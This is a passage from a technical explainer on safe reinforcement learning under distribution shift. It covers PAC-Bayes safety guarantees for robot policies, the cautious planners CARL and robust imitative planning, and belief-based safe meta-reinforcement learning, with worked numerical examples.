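The same formula does not apply to the training environments, even if the agent has a long clean record in them by the end of training. The formula assumes that the policy was fixed before the environments were drawn, but training selects the policy for its success in those environments. A clean record in 1,000 training environments therefore does not support the 0.3% limit that the formula would give. Kenton and colleagues' DQN could perform perfectly on its training maps and still walk into lava on others.

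Selecting from even a small set of policies by their test results can invalidate the bound. Suppose that fifty policies each fail in 5% of environments and, for simplicity, that their failures are independent. Each has a 4.6% chance of getting through 60 environments without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is about 91%. A designer who tests all fifty and keeps one with no failures therefore learns almost nothing from its clean record.

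With fifty policies, the designer can easily correct for this by allowing each one a fiftieth of the total 5% chance of error. This replaces the 3 in $3/N$ with $\log(50/0.05)$, or about 6.9, and raises the number of clean environments needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 688. The correction grows with the number of policies that training could have chosen, so it has no finite value for a neural network, whose weights have infinitely many possible settings.

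The designer can avoid the whole problem by keeping some environments out of training and testing the finished policy on them once. That works well when a simulator can easily produce new environments. When there are only a few hundred scanned rooms or real objects, keeping some for testing leaves the agent fewer to learn from.

### Bounds for trained policies

PAC-Bayes bounds let the same environments be used for both training and certification. The name combines "probably approximately correct", a standard form of guarantee in learning theory, with the Bayesian idea of updating a prior. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) extended these bounds from supervised learning to robot control by treating each whole environment as one data point.

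The designer first chooses a prior $P_0$, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the training environments. Training then produces a second distribution $P$, and the robot draws its policy from $P$. If every run has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $N$ training environments,

$$C_{\mathcal D}(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \log\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}} .$$

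The left side is the expected cost in a new environment from the same distribution $\mathcal D$. $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the training environments. $D(P\,\|\,P_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training has moved $P$ from the prior. If training changes nothing, the divergence is zero. If training settles on one of fifty policies that began with equal weight, the divergence is $\log 50$, or about 3.9. The bound therefore includes a penalty for how much the policy has been tailored to its training environments, and this penalty shrinks as $N$ grows. The prior need not be accurate, although a poor one will usually make the bound loose.

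Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the right-hand side, so the policy distribution moves away from the prior only if this lowers the training cost enough to offset the increase in the square root. They calculate the final bound with a tighter version of the same theorem. The simple version is quite weak for small samples. With 100 environments and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is at least 0.195 even if the divergence is zero.

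They tested the method on a simulated ground robot driving at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 cylinders. A depth sensor measured the distance to obstacles along 20 rays, and the robot chose among 50 simple rules for turning away from nearby obstacles. The cost was 1 for a run with a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the collision rate. The limits below hold at 99% confidence, and the measured rates come from 100,000 sampled environments.

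| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on collision rate | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The guarantee held in every case, and with 100 environments it was about twice the measured rate. The right-hand column looks odd at first.

Using a hundred times as many environments nearly halved the guaranteed limit, but the robot hit things about as often as before. With only fifty rules to choose from, 100 environments were probably enough to find a good one. The additional environments mainly helped establish how good it was.

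When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the fifty rules with a more flexible controller that had ten adjustable parameters, again with 100 environments, the measured collision rate fell to about 7.5%, but the guaranteed limit rose to 22.4%. Training a neural network on 2,000 objects to choose how a robot arm should grasp an object gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%.

These guarantees may be no better than those from a simple held-out test. Suppose the designer of the ground robot had trained on 500 of 1,000 environments and tested once on the other 500. With a collision rate of 8.4%, the test would typically have given a 99% limit of about 12%, much the same as the PAC-Bayes figure. PAC-Bayes is more attractive when training on fewer environments would make the policy much worse.

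Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone through real obstacle courses, using a simulated depth sensor. Training in 1,000 simulated environments had given a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This result is consistent with the guarantee but is only weak evidence for it, because with so few trials the true success rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence.

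*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combined PAC-Bayes bounds with a mechanism that intervenes during the run. The robot navigates indoors by camera and trains in two stages before it enters a real building. The second stage, Lab, is more realistic and more safety-critical than the first. The robot learns a safety critic, a network that scores how close a state is to unavoidable failure. The critic's training draws on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory used to find the states from which a system can still avoid failure. When the score passes a threshold, a backup policy steers the robot away from obstacles. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' blocker, this kind of critic is meant to trigger while there is still time to avoid the collision.

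For the last step, from Lab to the real world, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* reports guaranteed lower bounds of 70 to 90% on expected performance and safety in unseen environments, which still allow failure in 10 to 30% of environments. The researchers also tested the robot in ten real indoor spaces. By the counting rule, even ten spaces without a failure would support an upper limit of only about 26% on the failure rate, so a test of this size can do little to tighten the guarantee.

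### If the target comes from somewhere else

The counting bound and the PAC-Bayes bound both assume that the target environment comes from the same distribution as the environments used for the estimate. If those environments are simulated, the bounds apply only to the simulator's distribution. Neither covers a car wider than any the simulator could produce, or a kind of floor it never included.

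Majumdar and colleagues relax this assumption for limited shifts. The designer supplies an upper limit $B$ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target distribution from the training distribution, and the bound holds for every target distribution within that limit. In their test, the training environments favoured thin cylinders, while the target environments had cylinders of all sizes within the same range, which made $B$ about 0.082. With 5,000 training environments, the bound on the collision rate in the target distribution was 19.7%, and the measured rate was 8.2%. Without a shift, the bound for the same number of environments was 7.0%.

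More environments cannot remove the extra allowance. If the true collision rate in the training distribution is 5.6%, a shift of this size could by itself raise the rate to about 17%, so the limit cannot fall below that. The designer cannot estimate $B$ from the training data and has to know it or assume it. If the target distribution includes anything that had zero probability in training, the divergence is infinite and the bound no longer limits the collision rate.

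### Number and variety

Using more environments makes the risk estimate more precise for the distribution they come from, and their variety determines which distribution that is. Kenton and colleagues' 1,000 maps differed only in layout, so another thousand like them would have added no new kinds of hazard.

How many environments an agent needs to behave well also depends on how it learns. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, an early study of CoinRun, found that agents with an unrestricted supply of levels did best and that the baseline agents struggled to generalise from 500 levels. But one network architecture generalised much better than another at every number of levels. These results suggest that no single number of environments will be enough for every agent, though they measure how well agents completed levels, not how often they came to harm.

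A sample can also contain too few examples of a rare condition, even when the distribution includes it. Suppose a car will meet ice on one road in a hundred, and a designer tests it on 600 roads drawn at their natural frequency, with no failures. The upper limit on the overall failure rate is then about 0.5%. On its own, that limit would still allow the car to crash on half of all icy roads, because so few roads are icy. Lowering the limit for icy roads to 5% with this kind of sampling would take about 6,000 roads without a failure, about 60 of them icy. The designer could get the same assurance about ice by testing 60 icy roads without a failure, but only if someone has identified ice as a condition to test.

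## Planning for bad outcomes while adapting

An agent with even a rough estimate of risk needs a way to act on it. The simplest way is to change only the rule it uses to rank plans, while keeping the model it learned during practice and the fine-tuning that naive adaptation uses. Zhang and colleagues took this approach in CARL, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020 and compared directly with naive adaptation. Another paper at the same conference introduced robust imitative planning, which applies a similar idea to self-driving cars that learn from demonstrations.

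### How CARL chooses an action

Pretraining starts with random actions in one training environment, which produce the first records. For each later practice episode, the simulator draws $z$ uniformly from the training range. The agent retrains its ensemble on all the records so far, then plans its actions during the episode and adds the new records. Each record includes a label for whether the next state was catastrophic. In three of Zhang and colleagues' four tasks, a catastrophe during practice doesn't end the episode, so the agent can, for example, continue with a wheel on the curb and record what happens next.

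At every time step, in practice and afterwards, the agent plans as follows:

1. It samples candidate sequences of future actions. In the driving task it samples 400, each 25 steps long.
2. For each candidate, it sends many particles, or imagined runs, forward from the current state.
3. It scores the candidate from its particles.
4. It keeps the 40 best candidates, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats the scoring.
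5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real next state, and starts again.

During practice, the score of an action sequence $A$ is the average reward over its particles:

$$R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of particles and $r^i$ is the total reward that particle $i$ collects along its whole path. Naive adaptation keeps using this score in the target environment, while CARL switches to a cautious score as soon as it enters that environment.

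The agent then fine-tunes its model on the old and new records together. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the practice data made adaptation more stable, and they expect the range of imagined outcomes to narrow as the model fits the target environment. This narrowing could be slow because practice data may still dominate the records. In the driving task, the agent had about 100 practice episodes and ten target episodes, so if all episodes were equally long, fewer than one record in ten would come from the target environment even at the end.

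### Two cautious scores

CARL comes in two versions. CARL (Reward) ignores the best outcomes and scores a plan by the rest:

$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}(r)} r^i .$$

The term $v_{100-\gamma}(r)$ is the reward below which $100-\gamma$ per cent of the particles fall. The planner therefore drops the best $\gamma$ per cent of outcomes, where $\gamma$ is the caution parameter. At $\gamma = 0$ the score is the ordinary average. Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 50, which keeps the worst half. They describe the score as the mean of the remaining outcomes, although the formula divides by all $N$ particles. This doesn't change which plan scores highest, because it scales down every plan's score by the same factor. Financial analysts use the same kind of tail mean, called conditional value at risk, to judge how badly an investment might do.

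In an alternative abstract for the work, which calls the method RADA, Zhang and colleagues describe a more extreme rule. They judge each plan only by its worst outcome and choose the plan whose worst outcome is best.

CARL (State) keeps the average reward and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A), \qquad g(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} p_t .$$

Here $H$ is the length of the plan and $p_t$ is the predicted probability that the state at step $t$ is catastrophic. $g$ is the sum of these probabilities along the path, so it is the expected number of catastrophic states and can exceed 1. For example, a plan with a predicted probability of 0.3 at each of five steps has $g = 1.5$. This version needs the catastrophe labels from practice, whereas CARL (Reward) needs only the rewards.

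Zhang and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 10,000 times the number of networks in the ensemble, or 50,000 for the five networks in the driving task. They calculate $p_t$ as the share of networks that predict a catastrophe, so each network that predicts one at a given step lowers the plan's score by 10,000, while reaching the goal adds only 100. In effect, the planner first finds the plans with the least predicted danger, then chooses among those by reward.

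### One corner, scored three ways

Suppose the agent imagines ten outcomes for each of two ways round the corner. These numbers are invented for the example.

| Plan | Ten imagined rewards | Mean | Mean of the worst five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn | −100, 96, 97, 98, 99, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105 | 80.5 | 58 |
| Wide turn | 66, 67, 68, 69, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74, 75 | 70.5 | 68 |

Naive adaptation compares the plans' mean outcomes and takes the tight turn. CARL (Reward) compares the means of each plan's worst five outcomes and takes the wide turn. If the planner drops only each plan's best three outcomes, the tight turn still scores higher, 70.4 to 69, but it scores lower once the planner drops the best four.

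For CARL (State), suppose the one bad outcome puts the car on the curb for a single step, so that $g = 0.1$ for the tight turn and 0 for the wide one. The tight turn then scores $80.5 - 0.1\lambda$, which is below the wide turn's 70.5 when $\lambda$ is above 100. If the car stays on the curb for five steps in that outcome, $g$ rises to 0.5 and the threshold for $\lambda$ drops to 20.

The two versions can choose different turns. Suppose clipping the curb only slows the car down, and the bad outcome earns 50 instead of −100. The worst five outcomes of the tight turn then average 88, and CARL (Reward) takes it because it measures danger only by low reward. CARL (State) still avoids the tight turn because hitting the curb is labeled catastrophic regardless of the reward.

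Caution can also fade as the model learns, without anyone turning it off. Suppose the model learns after a few turns that this car is narrow, and the −100 becomes 100. The worst five outcomes of the tight turn now average 98, so CARL (Reward) takes it. If the −100 came from a gust of wind instead, it would stay among the imagined outcomes however long the agent drove, and the agent would keep taking the wide turn. The tail mean treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. Neither score rewards an action for revealing the car's width, and doing so requires a different kind of planning.

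### Four experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in simulation on four tasks, with target environments mostly outside the training range.

| Task | Hidden variable | Training range | Target values | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | Pole falls below the cart, or cart leaves the rail |
| Half-cheetah | Disabled joint | A random joint each time | Front foot, never disabled in practice | Head touches the floor |
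| Driving | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.075, 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175, 0.2 | Car touches the edge of the road |
| Ball rotation | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.0255, 0.0265, 0.0275, 0.028, 0.0285, 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

In cart-pole, a cart moves along a rail to balance a hinged pole. The half-cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. In the ball task, a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotates two balls in its palm. PETS, CARL's usual planner, could not learn this task, so the researchers built both CARL and the naive baseline on a related planner called PDDM. The shifts vary widely in size. The longest pole is more than three times the length of any practice pole, but the largest ball is only about 7% bigger than the largest practice ball.

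The main comparison is with MB + Finetune, the naive method, which pretrains in the same environments for the same number of episodes and fine-tunes in the target environment in the same way. In the code released as *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings*, both methods use the same program, but MB + Finetune runs with catastrophe prediction off and the tail mean set to include every outcome.

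All results are averages over ten random seeds. Zhang and colleagues plot the catastrophe counts instead of tabulating them, and in the text they mostly report which method had more catastrophes. For the plots over time, the highest possible count was 30 in cart-pole and driving (six rounds of five test runs) and 450 in the ball task (fifteen rounds of thirty). The main text describes the procedure differently, with ten adaptation episodes in cart-pole, driving and half-cheetah, and fifteen episodes of 35 runs each in the ball task.

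Driving gave the clearest result in CARL's favour. As the car got wider, the naive method collided more often and earned less reward, while CARL (State) generally avoided collisions better than any other method. At a width of 0.2, twice as wide as the widest practice car, every other method hit the edge in nearly every round. CARL (State) hit it much less often, and even less often as it adapted. It was also the only method that completed the turn.

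In cart-pole, the benefit was smaller than it appears from the rewards. At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all methods, including CARL (State), failed in every adaptation episode. Both versions of CARL earned more at the longest length, with best rewards above 70, because they kept the pole up longer before it fell. If dropping the pole caused damage, the cautious agent would have caused it about as often as the naive one.

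On the half-cheetah, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400 after ten adaptation episodes and had the fewest catastrophes. The naive method, which uses no caution, reached nearly 1,200, while CARL (Reward), which is pessimistic about reward, reached only about 750.

In the ball task, CARL (State) dropped fewer balls than the naive method at all six sizes and earned more reward at five of them. CARL (Reward) dropped balls more often than either. Each of PDDM's networks predicts a single next state, not a distribution, so the spread of predicted outcomes came entirely from disagreement among the ensemble's three networks. Three may be too few to estimate a tail mean well.

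In cart-pole and driving, CARL (State)'s caution made it earn slightly less reward than the naive method when the target environment resembled the practice environments. In those targets, MB + Finetune already earned high rewards with few catastrophes.

### Caution or extra information

MB + Finetune is a good baseline, but unlike CARL (State), it doesn't use a cautious score or the catastrophe labels. An agent that learns only from reward may find that touching the edge of the road slightly reduces its reward, but it cannot learn that the designer has ruled the edge out. Some of CARL (State)'s advantage may therefore come from the labels and the very large penalty rather than from its handling of uncertainty. Penalising the catastrophes predicted by a single network would help separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

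CARL (Reward) is the cleaner test because it has the same information as the naive method and differs only in which outcomes it counts. It did better on the longest pole, but it did not solve the turn with the widest car and did worse on the half-cheetah and in the ball task. These results support penalising labelled catastrophes much more strongly than they support pessimism about reward.

The researchers also ran the planner with and without the catastrophe penalty, using the same network weights and starting from the same moment, so any difference in behaviour came from the penalty. With a car of width 0.15, the standard planner clipped the corner, while CARL (State) drove more slowly, swung wide and completed the turn. In some runs it swung so wide that it had to back up before finishing. With a pole of length 1.0, CARL (State) used much more of the rail to keep the pole upright, which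 lowered the risk of the pole falling but raised the risk of running off the end. With the penalty, the half-cheetah angled its front leg differently and recovered when its disabled foot ended up too far back.

### Budgets and measures

Two other baselines learned a policy without a dynamics model. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains a policy against an opponent that pushes the robot. PPO-MAML uses meta-learning to train a policy that can adapt to a new environment with a few updates. Zhang and colleagues gave RARL either 2 or 20 times as many practice episodes as CARL, and PPO-MAML 1,500 times as many, because these methods needed more data to train well.

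With 20 times the practice, RARL was competitive with both versions of CARL except in the environments farthest from the training range. On the half-cheetah it earned nearly 1,200, like the naive method, but the cheetah's head hit the floor in every round. PPO-MAML failed in nearly every cart-pole episode, even inside the training range, and the researchers left it out of the driving and ball results because its training was unstable. It is hard to set a fair practice budget for methods that learn so differently. The results show that CARL needs less practice than these baselines, but they are only weak evidence on whether caution beats robustness in general. The comparison with MB + Finetune is more informative because that method had the same budget as CARL.

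Zhang and colleagues' reward measure can also mislead. They take each seed's highest reward in any adaptation episode so far, then average over seeds. An agent that earns 90 once and 10 nine times scores 90, while one that earns 80 every time scores only 80, although most people would prefer the second as a driver. The measure can never fall, and it tends to rise even if the agent learns nothing, since the best of ten random attempts is usually better than the first. A rising reward curve is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. The falling collision rate in the driving task is better evidence, because the way collisions are counted doesn't make the rate fall.

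### How much caution

CARL (State) has a second setting, a threshold $\beta$. In the formula in the paper's appendix, $p_t$ is the share of networks whose predicted probability of a catastrophe is above $\beta$. The main text instead describes an average of the networks' probabilities. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for all their main results.

The threshold discards a lot of information. A pooled network should predict a 0.4 chance of contact when the car's centre is 0.04 from the edge of the road, but this is below the threshold, so the penalty is zero. With perfect networks, the penalty would begin only where half of the practice cars touch the edge, so it would not protect the wider half. The real planner probably keeps a larger margin, because its imagined paths vary and the penalty is so large that a few paths straying too close to the edge are enough to reject a plan.

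A lower threshold should therefore make the agent safer, but in the driving task it made the agent perform much worse. At $\beta = 0.25$ the agent often did not turn at all, and sometimes, while avoiding the corner, it hit other edges of the road not seen in training. At $\beta = 0.75$ it had the most collisions with wide cars, as expected, though it did best inside the training range. In cart-pole and the ball task, the three settings performed similarly. On the half-cheetah, the lowest threshold kept the robot's head off the floor for longer in the first few rounds, but the two higher ones earned more reward in the end.

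CARL-blog, a student project from a TU Berlin course in winter 2022–23, varied the other two settings in cart-pole, at pole lengths of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At length 1.0, CARL (State) with a doubled penalty had no catastrophes during adaptation. At 1.5, the most pessimistic version of CARL (Reward), with $\gamma = 70$, failed in every round except the last, though it reached a reward above 190, compared with about 123 for the next best version. At 2.0, every version failed in every round.

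The project used one run per setting, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Chance is the more likely explanation for the penalty weight result. A 25-step plan in this task can earn a reward of about 25, and the original penalty is in the thousands, so halving or doubling the penalty should hardly ever change which plan ranks first. The finding for $\gamma$ is more plausible, since dropping more of the good outcomes can change the ranking of plans, but confirming it requires more than one run per setting.

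### Scoring a plan by its least favourable model

CARL learns by trial and error, at least in simulation. Many self-driving systems instead learn by imitating recordings of expert drivers. These systems have no rewards or catastrophe labels, but their predictions of what an expert would do can still be uncertain in a scene unlike any in their data. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, use this uncertainty in robust imitative planning (RIP).

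RIP trains an ensemble of networks on pairs of sensor readings $x$ and expert paths $y$. Each network outputs a probability density $q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high for paths that an expert would be likely to take in that scene. To drive towards a goal $\mathcal{G}$, the planner looks for the path with the highest value of

$$\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y).$$

The first term is the lowest score any network gives the path, and the second rewards paths that end near the goal. In familiar scenes the networks mostly give similar scores, so taking the minimum changes little. In an unfamiliar scene, one network may give a high score to a path that leads off the road, and taking the minimum keeps the planner from relying on that network alone.

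Suppose three networks assign path A log-densities of −1, −1 and −10, and each assigns path B −5. A planner that uses only the first network chooses A. A planner that averages the three also chooses A, because A's mean is −4 and B's is −5. A planner that scores each path by its lowest log-density chooses B, because A scores −10 and B scores −5. B isn't ideal under any of the networks, but it isn't very unlikely under any of them either.

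Filos and colleagues also tested the averaging version. It is more cautious than it looks, because averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean of the densities. If one network gives a path a density close to zero, the geometric mean is also close to zero, even if the other networks give it high densities. As a further baseline, they included a best-case version, which scores each path by the highest density any network gives it.

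They trained all the methods in one town of the driving simulator CARLA, using its built-in autopilot as the expert demonstrator. They then tested the methods on road layouts and traffic absent from the training data. A run succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an infraction, such as a collision or traffic violation. The single-model row in the table is a deep imitative model, an earlier method that uses one network of the same kind.

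| Method | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best case | 69% | 51% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |

The best-case version uses the same ensemble as the worst-case version but plans optimistically. At roundabouts, it succeeded in 6% of runs, compared with 42% for the worst-case version. An ensemble is therefore not enough by itself, and how the planner combines the scores matters a lot. However, planning for the worst case adds little over averaging the scores. Each method did better in two of the four settings, and the differences were within the reported errors.

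Those errors are large. On abnormal turns, the worst-case version leads the single model by 13 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 11 points. The averaging version completed more runs there than the single model but also had more infractions per kilometre, though the errors are too wide for that comparison to mean much. The roundabout results are more convincing, although a method that fails in 58% of runs is far from safe. Filos and colleagues say that the task requires better performance than RIP achieved.

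The problem had not shown up on an older benchmark because agents were tested on the same kinds of scenario they had trained on. On that benchmark, the single model and another imitation method trained in one town and completed almost 100% of their test runs in a second. At the new roundabouts, they completed 20% and 8%.

On real recordings from Boston and Singapore, the worst-case version predicted the driver's actual path more accurately than the single model did. In Boston, its average distance from that path was 3.29, compared with 3.64 for the single model. The best-case version's average was 3.53, so part of the improvement came from using an ensemble rather than from pessimism. No method controlled a car in this test, and the researchers could not ensure that the test scenes differed from the training scenes.

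### Asking the driver

Sometimes every available plan looks bad to at least one network. The adaptive version, AdaRIP, then asks an expert. It measures the variance of the networks' log-densities for the chosen path,

$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big],$$

and when $u$ exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the path. The car follows the expert's path, adds it to its data and updates its networks on the spot. Filos and colleagues choose the threshold on validation data so that the system misses no more than a set share of dangerous scenes.

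This works only if the models' disagreement rises early enough for a driver to react. For each method, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and measured the uncertainty four seconds beforehand, roughly a driver's reaction time. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood was not. On the tasks where RIP did worst, AdaRIP's success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. The expert in these tests was again the simulator's autopilot, so they did not include the delays or inattention possible with a human driver.

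CARL learns what its actions do in the new environment by trying them, which always carries some risk, while AdaRIP learns from demonstrations by someone who already knows how to drive there. But AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and tends to forget old skills as it learns new ones. Filos and colleagues leave both problems open. Training on old and new data together, as CARL does, is a common remedy for forgetting, but it slows adaptation.

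OATML's *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), a short companion article to the paper of the same title, adds that running several networks may take too long when a decision is urgent. In the paper's example of this trade-off, choosing from a library of 64 fixed paths was 20 times faster than searching for a new one and worked just as well in familiar scenes, but it was noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, where the right path may not be in the library.

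Better measures of uncertainty might also help. *Shifts* (2021) provides 600,000 scenes recorded by a self-driving fleet to test how well models predict other vehicles' movements when conditions change. It mentions using ensemble variance for planning and suggests that measures could be much more informative.

### Later methods

More recent work still checks a plan against several models but changes what the models describe and how the agent uses their disagreement.

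*Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) trains an ensemble of reward functions, so it models uncertainty about rewards rather than about the environment's dynamics. It builds a policy by repeatedly drawing $N$ candidate reward functions and improving the policy's results on the $k$ on which it performs worst. This closely resembles CARL's tail mean, but applies the pessimism during training. It also addresses a weakness of CARL (State), which relies on a designer to label catastrophes. In each of the paper's tasks, the agent behaved cautiously without task-specific safety information.

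*CAPSULE* (2026) aims for something stricter than a limit on expected cost. It pretrains a probabilistic ensemble on existing data, much as CARL does in simulation, then lets a reinforcement learning agent act in the environment and corrects its actions one at a time. The correction uses a control barrier function, a function of the state that is positive wherever the system is safe. An action is acceptable only if the function doesn't fall towards zero too fast, and this check accounts for the ensemble's uncertainty. The learned model is restricted so that an action's effect grows in proportion to its size, which makes the check quick to compute.

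Vignola and colleagues draw a finite set of possible dynamics models and require the policy to meet its cost budget in all of them. This differs from subtracting an average penalty. Suppose the budget is 1, and four models predict a cost of 0 for a policy while a fifth predicts 5. The average cost is 1, which is within the budget, but the joint requirement rules the policy out because it exceeds the budget in the fifth model. This applies the reasoning behind RIP's worst-case score to a safety limit. The approach also constrains epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration, so the agent needs no separate bonus for trying new things. The researchers tested it in simulation and on real robots.

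## Staying safe while finding out which environment this is

CARL's cautious scores steer the agent away from danger but give it no reason to find out which environment it is in. A driver who suspects ice will often brake lightly on an empty straight, well before the next bend, to feel whether the car slips. The driver loses very little by testing and afterwards knows how fast to take the bend. An agent can plan such tests if it treats its knowledge, as well as its location, as part of its situation.

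### Learning how to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it gets better at adapting to new ones. The simulator rewards the agent for the whole episode, including the early steps when the agent is still working out what $z$ is. If gathering information early leads to higher rewards later, training will favour it.

Li, Tang and Azizan (2026), in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, divide these methods into two broad groups. Gradient-based methods such as MAML look for network weights that a few updates can turn into a good policy for the new task. Belief-based methods keep the weights fixed after training and give the policy a summary of what the agent has observed so far. The best known are VariBAD and PEARL (unrelated to the emissions method of the same name). Li and colleagues build on belief-based methods because they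 represent the agent's uncertainty explicitly, while gradient-based methods reflect it only indirectly, in the policy's weights.

The summary that these methods approximate is the belief, $b$, which gives a probability to every possible value of $z$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and observing the result $o$, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(z) = \frac{P(o \mid s, a, z)\, b(z)}{\sum_{\bar z} P(o \mid s, a, \bar z)\, b(\bar z)} .$$

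Each value of $z$ gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the result. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the road either has good grip or is icy, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A light touch on the brakes makes the car slip 90% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on a road with grip. If the car doesn't slip, the probability of grip rises to $0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9$. A second test without a slip raises it to about 0.99. If the car slips on the second test instead, the two results cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5.

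### Safety depends on what the agent knows

Li and colleagues define a safety value for each combination of physical state, belief and action. It is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards, with $z$ drawn once from the belief and then fixed. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

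$$Q^*(s, b, a) = g(s) \sum_{o} P(o \mid s, b, a)\, V^*(s', b'), \qquad V^*(s, b) = \max_a Q^*(s, b, a).$$

Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 if it isn't. The result $o$ includes the next state $s'$, and $b'$ is the belief after the Bayesian update. The equation therefore accounts for what the agent will learn from an action as well as where the action will take it.

Take the icy road again, but suppose that the brake test is harmless and always gives the right answer. A fast car gets round the bend if there is grip and slides off if there is ice. Driving fast at once therefore has a safety value of

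$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5 .$$

If the agent tests the brakes first, it can drive fast when it finds grip and slowly when it finds ice. Both continuations are safe, so the test has a safety value of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1 .$$

Driving fast from the same spot has a safety value of 0.5 before the test. After the test, the value is 1 if the test shows grip and 0 if it shows ice. The value changes only because the agent has learned more about the road.

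In this example, driving slowly without a test is also perfectly safe. Testing increases reward by letting the agent drive fast on the half of roads where that is safe. But sometimes no action is safe under every value of $z$. Suppose a lorry joins the road just before the bend. On a dry road it comes up fast and hits any slow car, while on ice it drives slowly too. Driving fast is now safe only on a dry road and driving slowly is safe only on ice, so each has a safety value of 0.5. The agent's position has a safety value of 1 on the straight, where it still has room to test the brakes, but only 0.5 if it reaches the bend with its belief still at 50–50.

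If the test is only 90% reliable, as before, one test gives the agent a 90% chance of getting past the lorry and the bend. A second test doesn't improve that chance, because it either agrees with the first or contradicts it and leaves the agent guessing. Three tests and a majority vote raise the chance to about 97%. The safety of the position therefore depends partly on the length of straight road ahead, which limits how many tests the agent can run.

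### A version that a network can learn

The Bellman equation above is hard to use for training, because it can have more than one solution. For a parked car that will stay safe forever, it reduces to $V = V$, which is true of any number. Li and colleagues therefore add a safety discount $\gamma_h$, slightly below 1:

$$Q(s, b, a) = (1-\gamma_h)\, g(s) + \gamma_h\, g(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s, b, a)\, V(s', b') .$$

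For the parked car this becomes $V = (1-\gamma_h) + \gamma_h V$, which is true only if $V$ is 1. They prove that the discounted equation always has exactly one solution and that applying it repeatedly to any initial guess converges to that solution.

If the episode has a chance of $1-\gamma_h$ of ending after each step, the discounted value is also the probability that it ends before anything unsafe happens. As $\gamma_h$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the original value, but a lower $\gamma_h$ can hide distant danger. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, a state from which a crash is certain in exactly 10 steps has a value of about 0.10, which is low enough to reveal the danger. If the crash is equally certain but 300 steps away, the value is about 0.95.

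An exact belief is also hard to maintain. If width, grip and load each had 20 possible values, the agent would need to update 8,000 probabilities at every step. Li and colleagues replace the belief with an encoder, which takes the history of states, actions, rewards and safety readings. It outputs the mean and covariance of a bell curve over a short code, $\xi$. The agent draws a code from this curve and passes it to its other networks.

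The method, ISDAC, uses two pairs of networks. One pair learns to earn reward, and the other learns the safety value and a backup policy that maximizes it. At every step the reward-seeking policy proposes an action, and if that action's safety value is below $1-\delta$, the agent takes the backup policy's action instead. In the target environment the weights stay fixed, so the agent adapts only through its growing history.

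The threshold applies to one action at a time. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05, and the agent takes ten actions that each carry an immediate 5% risk but no later risk if nothing goes wrong. Every action passes the check, but the chance of getting through all ten safely is about 60%. A designer who wants 95% safety for a whole episode needs a much smaller $\delta$ or a running total of the risk taken.

The exact equation updates the belief on its right-hand side with the new result, but ISDAC's training loss uses the same code $\xi$ for the current step and the next. The safety network therefore gets no direct credit for an action that would make the code more accurate, such as the brake test. A single draw of the code also doesn't show how uncertain the encoder was. When the agent has almost no history, the draw may happen to resemble the code for a road with grip. These are inferences from the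 published loss, and Li and colleagues do not test how much they matter.

### The speed-limit experiments

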